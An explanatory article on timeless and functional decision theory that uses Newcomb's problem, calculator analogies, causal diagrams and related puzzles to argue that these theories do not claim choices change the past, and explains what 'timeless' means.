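# Common misconceptions about timeless and functional decision theory

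## What do timeless and functional decision theory tell an agent to do?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a computer program) should choose among options when it is unsure how each will turn out. Timeless decision theory (TDT) and its successor, functional decision theory (FDT), differ from older theories mainly in cases where someone has predicted the agent's choice or where someone else reasons the same way the agent does. In both theories, a choice is the result of a procedure, and the same procedure may run, or be part of someone's prediction, in more than one place. Under both, an agent should choose as if it were deciding the procedure's result in all of those places.

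Most of the argument about these theories goes back to one puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) describe it as follows in *Functional Decision Theory*. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, and box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). Before she arrived, a predictor forecast her choice and put the million in box B if and only if the forecast was that she would one-box. The predictor's past forecasts in similar games were right 99% of the time. The predictor has now left, and the contents of box B are fixed. The agent knows all of this. Dollars here stand for utility, so a second million is worth as much to her as the first.

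*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates the appeal of two-boxing by supposing that box B has no back and that a friend of the agent stands behind it. The friend can see whether the million is there but cannot signal to the agent. Whatever she sees, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone. The case for one-boxing is that nearly everyone who took both boxes received $1,000, while nearly everyone who took only box B received $1 million.

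### Newcomb's problem worked three ways

An agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal effects, holding fixed everything the act does not cause. Her choice cannot cause box B to fill or empty, so she treats its contents as fixed when she compares her options. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,001,000 plus (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which comes to *p* × $1,000,000 plus $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth exactly $1,000 more whatever *p* is, so she does not need to know how good the predictor is. But the predictor can follow this reasoning too, so CDT agents almost always find box B empty.

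Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news, that is, the act with the highest expected value conditional on doing it. If the agent learned that she had taken only box B, she would infer that the predictor had very probably foreseen it. That puts the value of one-boxing at 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. If she learned that she had taken both, she would infer that box B was very probably empty, and the value of two-boxing is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. So she takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 as EDT's value for one-boxing. This is a slip, since their own probabilities give $990,000, the figure they print for FDT.)

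An agent following FDT chooses the output of her decision function that would lead to the best outcome. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) contrast this with other theories, in which the agent considers which physical act would lead to the best outcome. In Newcomb's problem, the FDT agent reasons that the predictor used an accurate model of how she decides. If her way of deciding leads to one box, the model very probably did too, so box B is 99% likely to be full and her expected payoff is $990,000. If it leads to two boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty and her expected payoff is $11,000, so she takes one box.

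It helps to put every figure that could matter into one grid.

| | Take box B only | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Box B is 99% likely to be full | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Box B is 1% likely to be full | $10,000 | $11,000 |

A CDT agent compares figures within a row. She does not know which row she is in, but her act will not change it, and in each row the right-hand figure is larger by $1,000. EDT and FDT agents compare along the diagonal, $990,000 against $11,000. The EDT agent does so because her act is evidence about the row, and the FDT agent because the row depends on the same thing as her act. These different reasons lead to the same advice in Newcomb's problem, but not in every problem. In the smoking lesion, an imaginary case in which a hidden lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, standard EDT advises against smoking and FDT does not.

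One-boxing would still be the better choice on the diagonal comparison if the predictor were much less accurate than this one. If she is equally reliable about one-boxers and two-boxers, she only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time. The dispute between the theories therefore doesn't depend on whether near-perfect prediction of human beings is possible.

### Decision functions and calculators

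Yudkowsky and Soares say that the agent's act and the predictor's forecast both depend on the agent's decision function, the abstract rule that takes beliefs, goals and observations and gives an act. A brain or a program carries out this rule in roughly the way a pocket calculator carries out addition. Unlike the calculator, addition is not a physical object in one place, and any number of other machines can do the same sum.

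Their main illustration uses two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. The machines may differ in make and wiring, and no signal passes between them. Still, somebody who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure of finding 7336 on the other. She cannot be quite certain, because she may have misread the display or a cosmic ray may have struck a circuit. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation at work here subjunctive dependence. It holds between two things that both depend on the output of the same function, whether or not one of them causes the other. (The subjunctive is the grammatical mood of "if it were": if the sum were different, both displays would be different.)

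Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, since she would have written something else if the calculator had shown something else.

Two calculators can also match without subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris and a calculator in Tokyo both happen to be pink. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. The colours, unlike the sums, are not outputs of the same function, so there is no subjunctive dependence between them. An FDT agent choosing a colour for the Paris calculator would therefore not imagine the Tokyo calculator changing colour too.

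Yudkowsky and Soares argue that calculators can give matching answers without a common cause, such as the same factory or engineering tradition. Two calculators at opposite ends of the universe would agree even if the species that built them had discovered arithmetic independently. Yudkowsky's 2010 paper gives a more exact argument, from which TDT grew. It places one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. An observer has inspected both machines transistor by transistor and knows that they work. She has not done the multiplication, but a trustworthy source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and she gives each a probability of 50%. She might pay $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the calculator in Mongolia shows 669,186, and $1 for a similar bet on the one on Neptune showing 669,168. She would not pay $0.10 for a bet that returns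 $100 only if both happen.

An ordinary causal diagram cannot represent this sensible pattern of betting. Once the observer knows the complete physical state of both machines, nothing in the diagram connects the displays, so she would have to treat them as two independent coin tosses and give the mismatch a probability of 25%. In fact, she sees them as connected because she does not know the result of a piece of arithmetic, and inspecting the machines' physical state does not tell her. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node to the diagram for the result of the abstract computation, with an arrow to each display. TDT also treats the agent's own decision as the output of such a computation.

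In Newcomb's problem, the predictor takes the place of the second calculator. She doesn't need to run the agent's decision function, only to have an accurate model of it. If the model is imperfect, as with a predictor who is 99% accurate, her forecast is still linked to the agent's act, but less strongly. The agent asks, "What if this very decision process produced a different conclusion?" A fixed function cannot give a different output on the same input, so the question supposes something logically impossible (philosophers call this a counterpossible), which is a difficulty for the theory. But it is a different question from "What if I used some other decision process?" *Cheating Death in Damascus* states explicitly that FDT, like CDT and EDT, recommends acts rather than an algorithm to have. The algorithm matters only when the agent works out what else would be different if she chose differently.

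A variant in the same paper shows that the FDT agent's choice depends on how the predictor makes its forecast. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, that the agent has blue eyes, and that she knows the predictor looks only at eye colour. The predictor is still right about 99% of blue-eyed people. But as with the pink calculators, the match is only a correlation, because the agent's eye colour does not depend on the output of her decision function. Whatever she decides, the predictor has forecast two-boxing and left box B empty. One-boxing would get her nothing and two-boxing gets her $1,000, so the FDT agent takes both boxes.

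### The three formulas

CDT, EDT and FDT share a common skeleton. For each act, the agent goes through the states the world might be in, multiplies the value of each resulting outcome by a probability, and adds up the products. She then does whatever has the highest total. The theories differ only in which probability goes into the multiplication. *Cheating Death in Damascus* sets out the formulas in matching form:

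$$U_{\mathrm{EDT}}(a)=\sum_{s} P(s \mid a)\; u(o[a,s])$$

$$U_{\mathrm{CDT}}(a)=\sum_{s} P(s \mid do(\mathrm{Act}=a))\; u(o[a,s])$$

$$U_{\mathrm{FDT}}(a)=\sum_{s} P(s \mid do(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G)=a))\; u(o[a,s])$$

Here *a* is an act, *s* is a state of the world, *P* gives the agent's probabilities, and *u*(*o*[*a*, *s*]) is the value of the outcome when she does *a* in state *s*. *G* is a diagram of what depends on what.

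In the formula for EDT, the agent conditions on the act. She starts from her current beliefs, supposes that she in fact does *a*, and works out how probable each state is given that act. This keeps every correlation between the act and the world, whatever explains it. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of a full box is therefore 99% given one-boxing and 1% given two-boxing.

In the formula for CDT, the agent intervenes on the act. The *do* is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for an intervention, which sets one variable of a model directly and recomputes only what depends on it. The model is a set of variables joined by arrows, which under CDT run from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's predisposition to both her act and the prediction. The prediction determines what is in box B, and the act and box B together determine the payoff. Setting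 the act to "one box" changes the payoff, but the act does not affect the contents of box B, so their probability stays at *p*. The agent therefore ends up comparing figures within a row of the grid.

FDT also uses an intervention, but on the output of the agent's decision function. The diagram has a node for what that function yields, given her probabilities and her diagram. One arrow runs from that node to her act and another to the prediction, which again determines what is in box B. Setting the node therefore changes both the act and the prediction, so the box is 99% likely to be full if the node is set to "one box" and 99% likely to be empty if it is set to "two boxes". The paper summarizes this as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." For the method to work, *G* must record logical as well as causal dependence, whereas under CDT it only needs to record causal dependence.

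In both cases the agent intervenes within her own model. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that when she changes a variable to compare her options, she changes only a representation in her head, not the thing it represents. They call the altered representation she builds for each option a hypothetical, and they liken it to notes on scratch paper.

FDT appears on both sides of its own formula, but this circularity is harmless. An agent can use a variable for the output of her own procedure before she knows its value, just as one can write *x* for the answer to a sum before working it out. The variable also has to name the procedure that contains it. For this, Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a 1938 theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene, which implies that a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

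For most everyday choices, the three formulas give the same number. They agree whenever the agent's act is correlated only with its own effects. If someone is choosing between two trains, for example, all three give the same answer as long as nobody is forecasting the choice and nobody else is deciding by the same reasoning. The theories can differ only when a correlation has another source, such as a lesion, a predictor or (in the twin prisoner's dilemma) a second person who thinks exactly as the agent does.

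### Origins and standing

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about TDT on the online forum LessWrong in the summer of 2009. According to *Timeless Decision Theory*, an entry in the forum's wiki, Wei Dai developed updateless decision theory (UDT) in response to some of that writing. In a 2009 post, Dai proposed that an agent choose the best plan for how to act on each possible observation, judging plans by the beliefs she held before observing anything. The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published Yudkowsky's full paper on TDT in 2010. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares presented FDT in a paper, intending it to cover what TDT and UDT have in common. They invited Dai to be a co-author, but he declined because he wanted UDT to be much closer in spirit to EDT, while the paper describes FDT as a relative of CDT. Benjamin Levinstein and Soares published a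 paper on FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, a leading philosophy journal, in May 2020. Both papers on FDT credit earlier philosophers with related ideas, including David Gauthier, Christopher Meacham and Wolfgang Spohn.

Academic decision theorists mostly reject FDT or leave it aside. Their main debate is between CDT and EDT, which Levinstein and Soares describe as the leading contenders even while arguing that both fail. Decision theorists also disagree about Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky recalls that in the 1980s, when the philosopher Ellery Eells was writing about it, decision theorists widely believed that two-boxing is rational and that the predictor merely punishes people for it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* describes intuitions about the case as strongly divided, so it does not count the case as decisive evidence for FDT.

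Yudkowsky and Soares, who proposed FDT, call it incomplete. It still lacks a satisfactory account of what would follow if a function had an output that it logically cannot have. It also needs a measure of similarity between algorithms, because a real predictor will at best run an approximation of the agent, and FDT must then specify how strongly the prediction is tied to the agent's action. Finally, it needs a way to discover subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment, as Pearl's methods do for causal dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this last gap perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. In the textbook puzzles they avoid it by drawing the dependence diagram themselves, in cases where most readers will agree on how it should look. There is not yet a general method for working out what FDT recommends in everyday situations.

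### Misreadings and objections

Timeless and functional decision theory are disputed and unfinished. Some complaints about them are misreadings, which disappear once the theory is described correctly, while others are objections that remain and need a different answer. A fairly reliable way to tell which is which is to draw the diagram for the case in question, work through the FDT formula step by step, and check whether the complaint is about anything in the diagram or the calculation.

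The eye-colour case refutes the claim that FDT is simply the policy of leaving $1,000 behind whenever someone with a good record of prediction is involved. But a causal decision theorist who claims that an agent should hold fixed whatever her act cannot cause can accept every line of the FDT calculation. She can also accept that FDT agents usually leave with a million dollars and that she usually leaves with $1,000. Her answer, which Yudkowsky and Soares report as the standard defence of two-boxing, is that Newcomb's problem happens to reward irrational people. They reply that the predictor pays for a choice, whatever reasoning led to it, so anybody can collect by predictably taking one box. They also return to the calculators, arguing that imagining the agent's act changing while the behaviour of her decision function stays the same is like imagining a sound calculator that shows 3159 for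 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. The causal decision theorist can answer that a calculator showing 3159 is a possible physical event, and that physical events are what agents bring about. At this point the two sides understand each other but disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when she imagines acting otherwise, and explaining FDT more carefully won't settle that.

The same sentence can often express either a misreading of FDT or an objection to it. Someone who says "The money is already in the box or it isn't" is misreading FDT if they think FDT agents deny this, since an FDT agent believes that the predictor acted yesterday and that the contents of the box are settled. They are objecting to FDT if they mean that the agent ought to treat the settled contents as the same in every option it considers.

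## Do these theories say that a choice changes the past?

No. An agent who follows TDT or FDT believes that the predictor finished her work before the choice and that nothing anyone does now will change it. But people who write about these theories, including those who proposed them, often use words that suggest otherwise.

### Where the idea comes from

The most misleading sentence is probably a slogan near the start of the 2017 paper on FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a rational agent asks which output of her decision procedure "causes the best outcome", whereas a CDT agent asks this about her physical acts. In Newcomb's problem, the best outcome involves a full box, and the predictor either filled that box yesterday or didn't. Anyone who takes "causes" literally will conclude that today's decision causes the predictor to have put the money there yesterday. Yudkowsky and Soares are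 using the word loosely. Their abstract uses "yield" instead, and they introduce the term "subjunctive dependence" to distinguish the relation from ordinary causal dependence. But they also write that the prediction depends, in a sense, on what the agent will do in the future, which is just as easy to misread.

The 2010 paper on TDT has a similar problem with "control" and "determine". Yudkowsky wants to say that a decision determines an outcome that is "already fixed". A thermostat controls a room's temperature by causing it to rise or fall, and most readers will assume that a decision determines the contents of a box in the same way.

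Supporters use the word "acausal", meaning "not causal", for connections like the one between agent and predictor. The word is easy to misread as causal in some sentences, such as the claim that sparing a murderer today might have the acausal consequence of more murders in the past. This means that if you are the sort of person who would spare a murderer, and people could tell, then would-be murderers had less reason to fear you. Every influence here runs forward in time, from your character to other people's estimate of it and then to what they did.

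Opponents of FDT complain that it requires agents to act as if effects could come before their causes. Some supporters recommend much the same thing as a shortcut. They suggest that when others can predict you, you should reason as if your decision could cause earlier events. People who repeat these descriptions can easily leave out the "as if", which makes FDT sound like it claims that choices change the past.

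The misreading also comes from assuming that it makes sense to do one thing for the sake of another only if the first helps bring about the second. On that assumption, FDT agents who take one box for the sake of a full box must think that their choice helps fill it. But an FDT agent rejects the assumption. She takes one box because a full box goes with that output of her decision function, and she doesn't think her act has to bring the full box about. A causal decision theorist can object that this is a bad reason to act, but the objection doesn't show that she believes her choice helps fill the box.

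### What the agent believes and what she imagines

Imagine Newcomb's problem spread over three days, with Fiona, a character from Yudkowsky and Soares who follows FDT, as the one choosing. On Monday, the predictor studies Fiona and builds a model of how she decides. On Tuesday, the predictor uses the model to forecast her choice, puts the million in box B or leaves it empty, and goes away. On Wednesday, Fiona chooses. Her way of thinking on Monday influences both Tuesday's forecast, because the predictor studied it, and Wednesday's choice, because she still thinks that way. No signal passes from her choice back to the forecast or to the box.

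Carl would agree with all of this. He and Fiona disagree only about how to compare options. When Fiona imagines taking one box, she supposes that the predictor very probably put the million in on Tuesday, and when she imagines taking both, that it very probably left the box empty. In both cases, the box's contents stay the same on Wednesday.

Yudkowsky points out that our notion of change comes from seeing the same thing at two times, such as an egg that is whole at seven o'clock and broken at eight. For Fiona to change the past, Tuesday's delivery would have to go one way until she chose and a different way afterwards. She doesn't believe this happens, and she expects a friend who can see inside the box to see the same thing before, during and after her choice. Suppose she reaches for box B alone, hesitates, and then takes both. Her hesitation doesn't change what is in the box. If the predictor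 foresaw it, the box was empty all along. If not, the box is still full and she gets $1,001,000.

Fiona can, without contradiction, be about 99% sure that the million is there and also think that it would probably be missing if she took both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a common objection, which is that she knows she is a one-boxer, so she should be nearly certain the box is full and might as well take both. They agree that she is nearly certain, but only because she is nearly certain that her decision function yields "one box". When she considers taking both, she has to imagine that it yields "two boxes", and in that case the predictor would probably have forecast two-boxing and left the box empty.

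They also deny that the theory involves backward causation. Fiona's reasoning, they write, contains no "appeal to a belief in retrocausal physics". If she understands modern physics, she will tell you that information cannot travel backwards in time. She just thinks that, because the predictor is good at reasoning about the function behind her act, it is foolish to imagine a different act without also imagining a different output from that function. Their denial would mean little if their formula needed backward causation to work, so the diagrams that go into the formula are worth checking.

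### The two diagrams, arrow by arrow

Carl and Fiona each use a diagram of Newcomb's problem. Leaving aside the predictor's 1% of errors, the two compare as follows.

| | Carl's diagram (CDT) | Fiona's diagram (FDT) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrow to the act | From his predisposition | From the output of her decision function |
| Arrow to the prediction | From his predisposition | From the output of her decision function |
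| Arrow from the prediction to box B | Yes | Yes |
| Arrows from box B and the act to the payoff | Yes | Yes |
| Arrow from the act to the prediction or to box B | None | None |
| What the agent sets by hand | The act | The output of the decision function |
| What the agent then recomputes | The payoff | The act, the prediction, box B and the payoff |

Neither diagram has an arrow from the act to the prediction or to box B, an arrow FDT would need if it relied on backward causation. Carl's and Fiona's diagrams have the same shape but differ in the top node and in where the agent intervenes.

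The 2017 paper includes a diagram with an arrow from the act to the agent's earlier predisposition. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to show which beliefs go together for Carl and for an agent who follows EDT. They warn in the caption that the arrow stands for a correlation in the agent's beliefs, not a cause, and Fiona's diagram has no such arrow.

The arrow from Fiona's decision function to the prediction starts from the function's output, which has no date, just as 678 × 987 did not begin to equal 669,186 on any particular day. The arrow is therefore not backward causation, even though Fiona runs the function on Wednesday and the prediction dates from Tuesday. Suppose that the calculator in Mongolia showed its answer on Tuesday, while nobody was looking, and that on Wednesday someone does the same multiplication on a pocket calculator. She now knows what the display in Mongolia showed on Tuesday,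 but she did not cause it to show that.

Yudkowsky admits that his diagrams, read directly, seem to show the result of a calculation causing changes in physical things. He cautions against reading them that way, and says he is not claiming that calculations exist somewhere on their own. He claims that our uncertainty about a calculation is related to our uncertainty about the displays that show its result in the same way that our uncertainty about a cause is related to our uncertainty about its effects, which is all the diagram requires.

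The calculator comparison is incomplete because Fiona chooses how many boxes to take, while the person with the calculator doesn't choose the product. Her choice is why her case feels like control, and this part of the worry takes longer to address.

### When the cause really does come later

Philosophers also discuss cases in which a later event does cause an earlier one. In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow reserves the word "foreknowledge" for beliefs caused by the future events they are about. Someone who knows that it will snow in Toronto next winter doesn't have foreknowledge in this sense, because her belief comes from past winters. A time traveller or the owner of a working crystal ball could have it. Newcomb's predictor doesn't, because her forecast comes from studying the agent beforehand.

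Suppose a fortune teller replaces the predictor. On Tuesday she looks into a crystal ball, and Wednesday's choice causes the image she sees. If the image shows the agent taking only box B, she puts the million in it. The image is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent does. Carl's diagram now needs arrows from his act to the image, from the image to the fortune teller's forecast, and from the forecast to box B. When he sets his act to "one box", he follows those arrows and finds that box B is 99% likely to be full. One-boxing is now worth $990,000 to him and two-boxing $11,000, so he takes one box. He is still following CDT, because he holds fixed only what his act does not cause, and here his act causes the contents of the box.

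This assumes that a CDT agent considers all the effects of its choice, including any in the past, and not every version of CDT clearly does. The philosopher David Lewis, one of CDT's main developers, judged acts by the objective chances at the time of choice, when the box is already full or empty. Gallow reports that Lewis thought foreknowledge "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". Gallow thinks that CDT, properly stated, faces no new problem from such cases.

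The crystal ball can now go next to some other ways of filling the box.

| How the money gets into box B | Does the act cause it? | Carl (CDT) takes | Fiona (FDT) takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The predictor used a model of how the agent decides | No | Both boxes | Box B only |
| The predictor looked only at the agent's eye colour | No | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Somebody watches the choice and then fills the box | Yes | Box B only | Box B only |
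| A fortune teller saw the choice in a crystal ball | Yes | Box B only | Box B only |

Carl's answers follow the second column, but Fiona's do not. She one-boxes against a predictor who used a model of her, even though she agrees with Carl that her choice doesn't affect what is in the box. If she believed in backward causation in this case, she would not need FDT, because CDT would then recommend one-boxing too.

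Fiona reasons the same way when there is no past event to influence. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two people who think exactly alike choose in separate rooms, and may well choose at the same moment. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Fiona cooperates because her choice and her twin's depend on the same function. Her argument is the same whether the twin chooses before her, at the same time or a week later.

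The order of events does matter to Carl, as shown by a puzzle that Nick Bostrom published in 2001 and Yudkowsky retells. The predictor may have filled box B already, or may be waiting to see the choice before filling it. A second, perfectly reliable predictor tells the agent that either she will take both boxes and the first predictor has not moved yet, or she will take only box B and the first predictor has already moved. If Carl expects to take both boxes, he must conclude that his choice will affect what goes into box B, so he should take only box B. If he expects to take only box B, he must conclude that he can't affect its contents, so he should take both. Fiona does not have this problem, because taking only box B goes with a full box in either case.

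Even when a choice causes an earlier event, it may not cause the one the chooser cares about. Gallow describes a Christmas Eve with two presents under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One holds a popular toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either present, and an oracle with foreknowledge tells you that the present you put it on will be the one with the toy. In an unpublished paper, the philosopher Roberts argues that putting the sticker on your own present is therefore a rational way of getting the toy, and concludes that doing so causes Santa to have given you the toy. Gallow disagrees. He argues that your choice and Santa's packing together determine whether the stickered present holds the toy, and that this fact causes the oracle's earlier report. Your choice therefore affects what the oracle said, but not what Santa packed. If Santa gave you the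 toy and you had put the sticker on your sister's present, you would still have got the toy.

Roberts infers that an act causes something from the claim that the act is a rational means to it. The argument that Fiona must believe in backward causation has the same form. Anyone who uses this inference against FDT has to defend it first, and Gallow gives a causal decision theorist's reasons for rejecting its conclusion.

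### Gardner's prime number

In 1974 Martin Gardner, who wrote a column on mathematical puzzles for *Scientific American*, gave a sharp version of the worry about changing the past. In his variant of Newcomb's problem, as Yudkowsky describes it, box B is transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. The agent gets $1 million if the number is prime, but has no calculator and cannot tell whether it is. The predictor chose a prime number if she expected the agent to take only box B, and a composite one otherwise. Gardner remarks that obviously no act of will can turn a composite number into a prime one.

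Small numbers are enough to show how this works. 8,053 is prime, and 8,051 is 83 × 97, but few people could say at a glance which is which. If the predictor is right, a one-boxer finds 8,053 on her slip and a two-boxer finds 8,051 on hers. Nobody has turned 8,051 into a prime. What differs between Fiona's hypotheticals is which number the predictor wrote down. (In Gardner's version she can already read the digits, which raises a separate question about choosing after seeing what is in the boxes.)

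Yudkowsky agrees with Gardner that nothing we do can change whether a number is prime, but he adds that nothing we do can change our own decisions either. This follows from treating a decision as the output of a computation. Running a given decision function on given beliefs can have only one result, just like testing whether 8,051 is prime, though nobody knows either result before doing the work. Gardner chose a prime number because he wanted something fixed. On Yudkowsky's view, the agent's choice is fixed in the same way, so the fact that the number is fixed is no reason to think it cannot be connected with the choice.

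He therefore proposes that decision theorists say that a decision "determines" an outcome, rather than "changes" it, whether or not the decision is itself deterministic. This only partly prevents misunderstanding. Dropping "changes" helps, because the word suggests that the past has two successive states. But "determines" can still suggest causation, as when we say that the position of a tap determines how much water comes out. In TDT, a decision determines an outcome in the way that the rules of multiplication determine what a working calculator will show.

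Someone can understand all of this and still think that the control is an illusion. Gallow isolates the question with a case in which you choose between a left box and a right box that have the same contents. Each holds $100 if a predictor forecast that you would take the left box, and $10 if she forecast the right. You are certain that the forecast is correct. Most people feel that they should go left. Gallow, who defends CDT, thinks that neither box is better and that the feeling is a mistake. Leaning towards the left gives you evidence that each box holds $100, so you control what it is reasonable for you to believe, and you confuse this with controlling what is in the boxes. A friend who could see $100 in both boxes would be dismayed to see you pay up to $90 to go left.

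Gallow aims this at evidential decision theorists, but it also applies to Fiona if the predictor used a model of how she decides. She too would pay almost $90 to go left. She would tell the friend that if her decision function had yielded "right", the friend would have been looking at $10 in each box. Gallow can reply that the friend is in fact looking at $100. Neither thinks that Fiona's choice changes what is in the boxes, so they disagree about which "what if" should guide her choice.

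### Imagining the impossible

Fiona's "what if" is difficult because it is a counterpossible, not because it involves time. Given her beliefs, her decision function can only output "one box", yet she has to work out what would follow if it output "two boxes". Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of such reasoning the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Suppose Fiona's beliefs already imply that her function yields "one box", and she adds the supposition that it yields "two boxes". She can now derive that box B is empty, that it is full, and any other claim. To avoid this, she needs a rule for deciding which beliefs to give up. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT with an operation that would take any logical statement and work out what else would be true if it were. They then say they don't know how to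 define this operation, and require the agent to start with a diagram instead. From the diagram, Fiona can see that the prediction varies with her function's output and that the price of bread does not. But whoever draws the diagram must already have decided what would be different if her function yielded "two boxes".

Yudkowsky and Soares find that the agent can't avoid the problem by asking what would happen if she used a different decision function, even though she could have been a different person. The predictor forecasts the output of the function she actually has, so the forecast doesn't change if she merely imagines herself using another one. For the forecast to change along with her act, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts it as if it behaved like the other one. She therefore still needs to know what would follow if her actual function gave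 an output that it cannot give.

They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, were false. Nobody has proved or refuted the conjecture, but either it or its negation is probably a contradiction. Fiona also only needs to know how a prediction of her act would differ if her function's output did, so she doesn't need a theory of every impossible supposition. People are fairly good at noticing when someone is predicting them.

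The comparison with mathematicians is imperfect. They don't know whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so when they work out what follows from it, they may be describing how things are. Fiona may be in the same position while she is still deliberating. But once she has decided to take one box, or if she is already all but certain that she will, asking what would follow from taking both means reasoning from something she believes is false. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves make a closer comparison, to the question of what certain curves would be like if Fermat's last theorem, which has been proven, were false. It is much less clear that this question has right and wrong answers.

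The other reply is that CDT agents also imagine things that cannot happen. Carl runs a fixed procedure on fixed beliefs, and that procedure yields "two boxes" as a matter of logic, so taking one box is impossible even as he considers it. The difference, according to Yudkowsky, is that a TDT agent doesn't yet know which of the worlds she imagines are impossible, while a CDT agent imagines worlds that he could know to be impossible. If the predictor is perfect, for example, Carl leaves with $1,000 and says that he would have left with nothing if he had taken only box B, which would require the perfect predictor to have been wrong.

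This parity is only partial. Carl supposes that his hand takes one box, which is possible in itself, since a muscle spasm or a push from a stranger could make it happen. Yudkowsky lets the causal decision theorist make this point: if an outside force unknown to the predictor presses the button for one box, the box will be empty. Carl's supposition becomes impossible only if we add that his decision function is working normally and controls his hand, whereas Fiona's is impossible as it stands. Carl can also use Pearl's methods to find his arrows. Fiona has no comparable methods, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this gives their formula shakier foundations than the one for CDT.

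Carl's hypotheticals can still lead him into bad bets. Suppose the predictor has filled box B in 63 of her last 100 games, and Carl, who has not yet worked out what he will do, gives it a 63% chance of being full. Yudkowsky adds a third button, which takes both boxes and stakes $100 on a bet that pays $500 if box B is full. Carl values the bet at $315 (0.63 × $500), so he presses the button. But the predictor foresaw that he would take both boxes, so box B is empty and he loses his $100. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Carl could have avoided this by first predicting his own choice and lowering the 63% accordingly. So a CDT agent has to know what he will do before he can decide well.

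Self-knowledge does not help in another case, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapt from an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. Death will come for Carl tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo, and has perfectly predicted which city Carl will be in. Carl values survival at $1,000,000. Someone offers to sell him a truly random coin for $1. Even Death cannot predict how it will land, so tossing it to choose a city would give Carl a 50% chance of living. Carl knows he is certain to die without the coin. But when he compares the two cities, he holds Death's location fixed and varies only his own, so the safer-looking city seems to give him at least a 50% chance already. He therefore turns down the coin and dies.

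Cases like this are a good reason to look for better hypotheticals than Carl's, but they don't supply the missing rules for Fiona's.

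## What is "timeless" about timeless decision theory?

"Timeless" in TDT refers to the output of an abstract computation, which has no date. The theory's recommendations are the same whether or not time is real. The name is easy to mistake for a claim that time is unreal, partly because Yudkowsky wrote about physics without time a year before he wrote about TDT.

### A node without a date

Yudkowsky's 2010 paper does not define "timeless" in the sections that explain TDT's diagrams, decision procedure and view of choice. Readers have to infer the meaning from how he uses the word, mainly in "timeless decision diagrams", his name for causal diagrams with added nodes for the results of computations.

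Most nodes in a causal diagram describe something at a particular time. For example, one diagram in the paper has separate nodes for a character named Andy at 7 a.m. and at 8 a.m. The node for the output of Andy's decision computation has no time attached. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem studies Andy at 7 a.m. and Andy chooses at 8 a.m. The undated node then has one arrow to the prediction and another to Andy's choice.

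Leaving that node undated avoids two problems. If it were dated 8 a.m., the arrow to the forecast would run backwards in time, and the theory would need backward causation. If it were dated before 7 a.m., it would describe an earlier state of Andy that his act does not affect, like the predisposition in CDT's diagram.

Andy still deliberates in time, and the predictor still works on her model in time. Only the output of the function they compute is timeless.

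The name puzzled people from the start. In August 2009, Wei Dai complained that Yudkowsky could have saved people a lot of guessing by mentioning earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty (uncertainty about the results of computations). Yudkowsky (2009) replied with a summary of the theory in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. The one-sentence version, which does not mention time, is that an agent should choose as though controlling the output of the abstract computation it carries out.

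### The physics posts

The confusion with physics comes from three posts by Yudkowsky (2008). *Timeless Physics* (27 May) presented the ideas of Julian Barbour, a physicist who holds that time is not fundamental. *Timeless Causality* (29 May) and *Timeless Control* (7 June) followed.

Barbour (2009) argues in *The Nature of Time* that physics does not need duration as a basic concept, because duration and the behaviour of clocks emerge from "a timeless law that governs change". He therefore keeps change but drops time as a separate quantity in which change takes place.

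*Timeless Physics* introduces this with a thought experiment. Suppose everything in the universe, including every clock and brain, stopped for ten million years and then carried on. Nobody could ever detect the pause, and no physical relation would be any different, so it is unclear what it would mean for those years to have passed. The post then turns to quantum mechanics, which describes the universe with a function ψ(*r*, *t*) that assigns a complex number to every arrangement *r* of all the particles at every time *t*. Because the universe keeps expanding, no arrangement recurs. Every clock reading and memory is part of some arrangement. The arrangement therefore already shows what time it is, and on Barbour's proposal physicists can drop *t*. This leaves an unchanging structure, with "earlier" and "later" as relations inside it.

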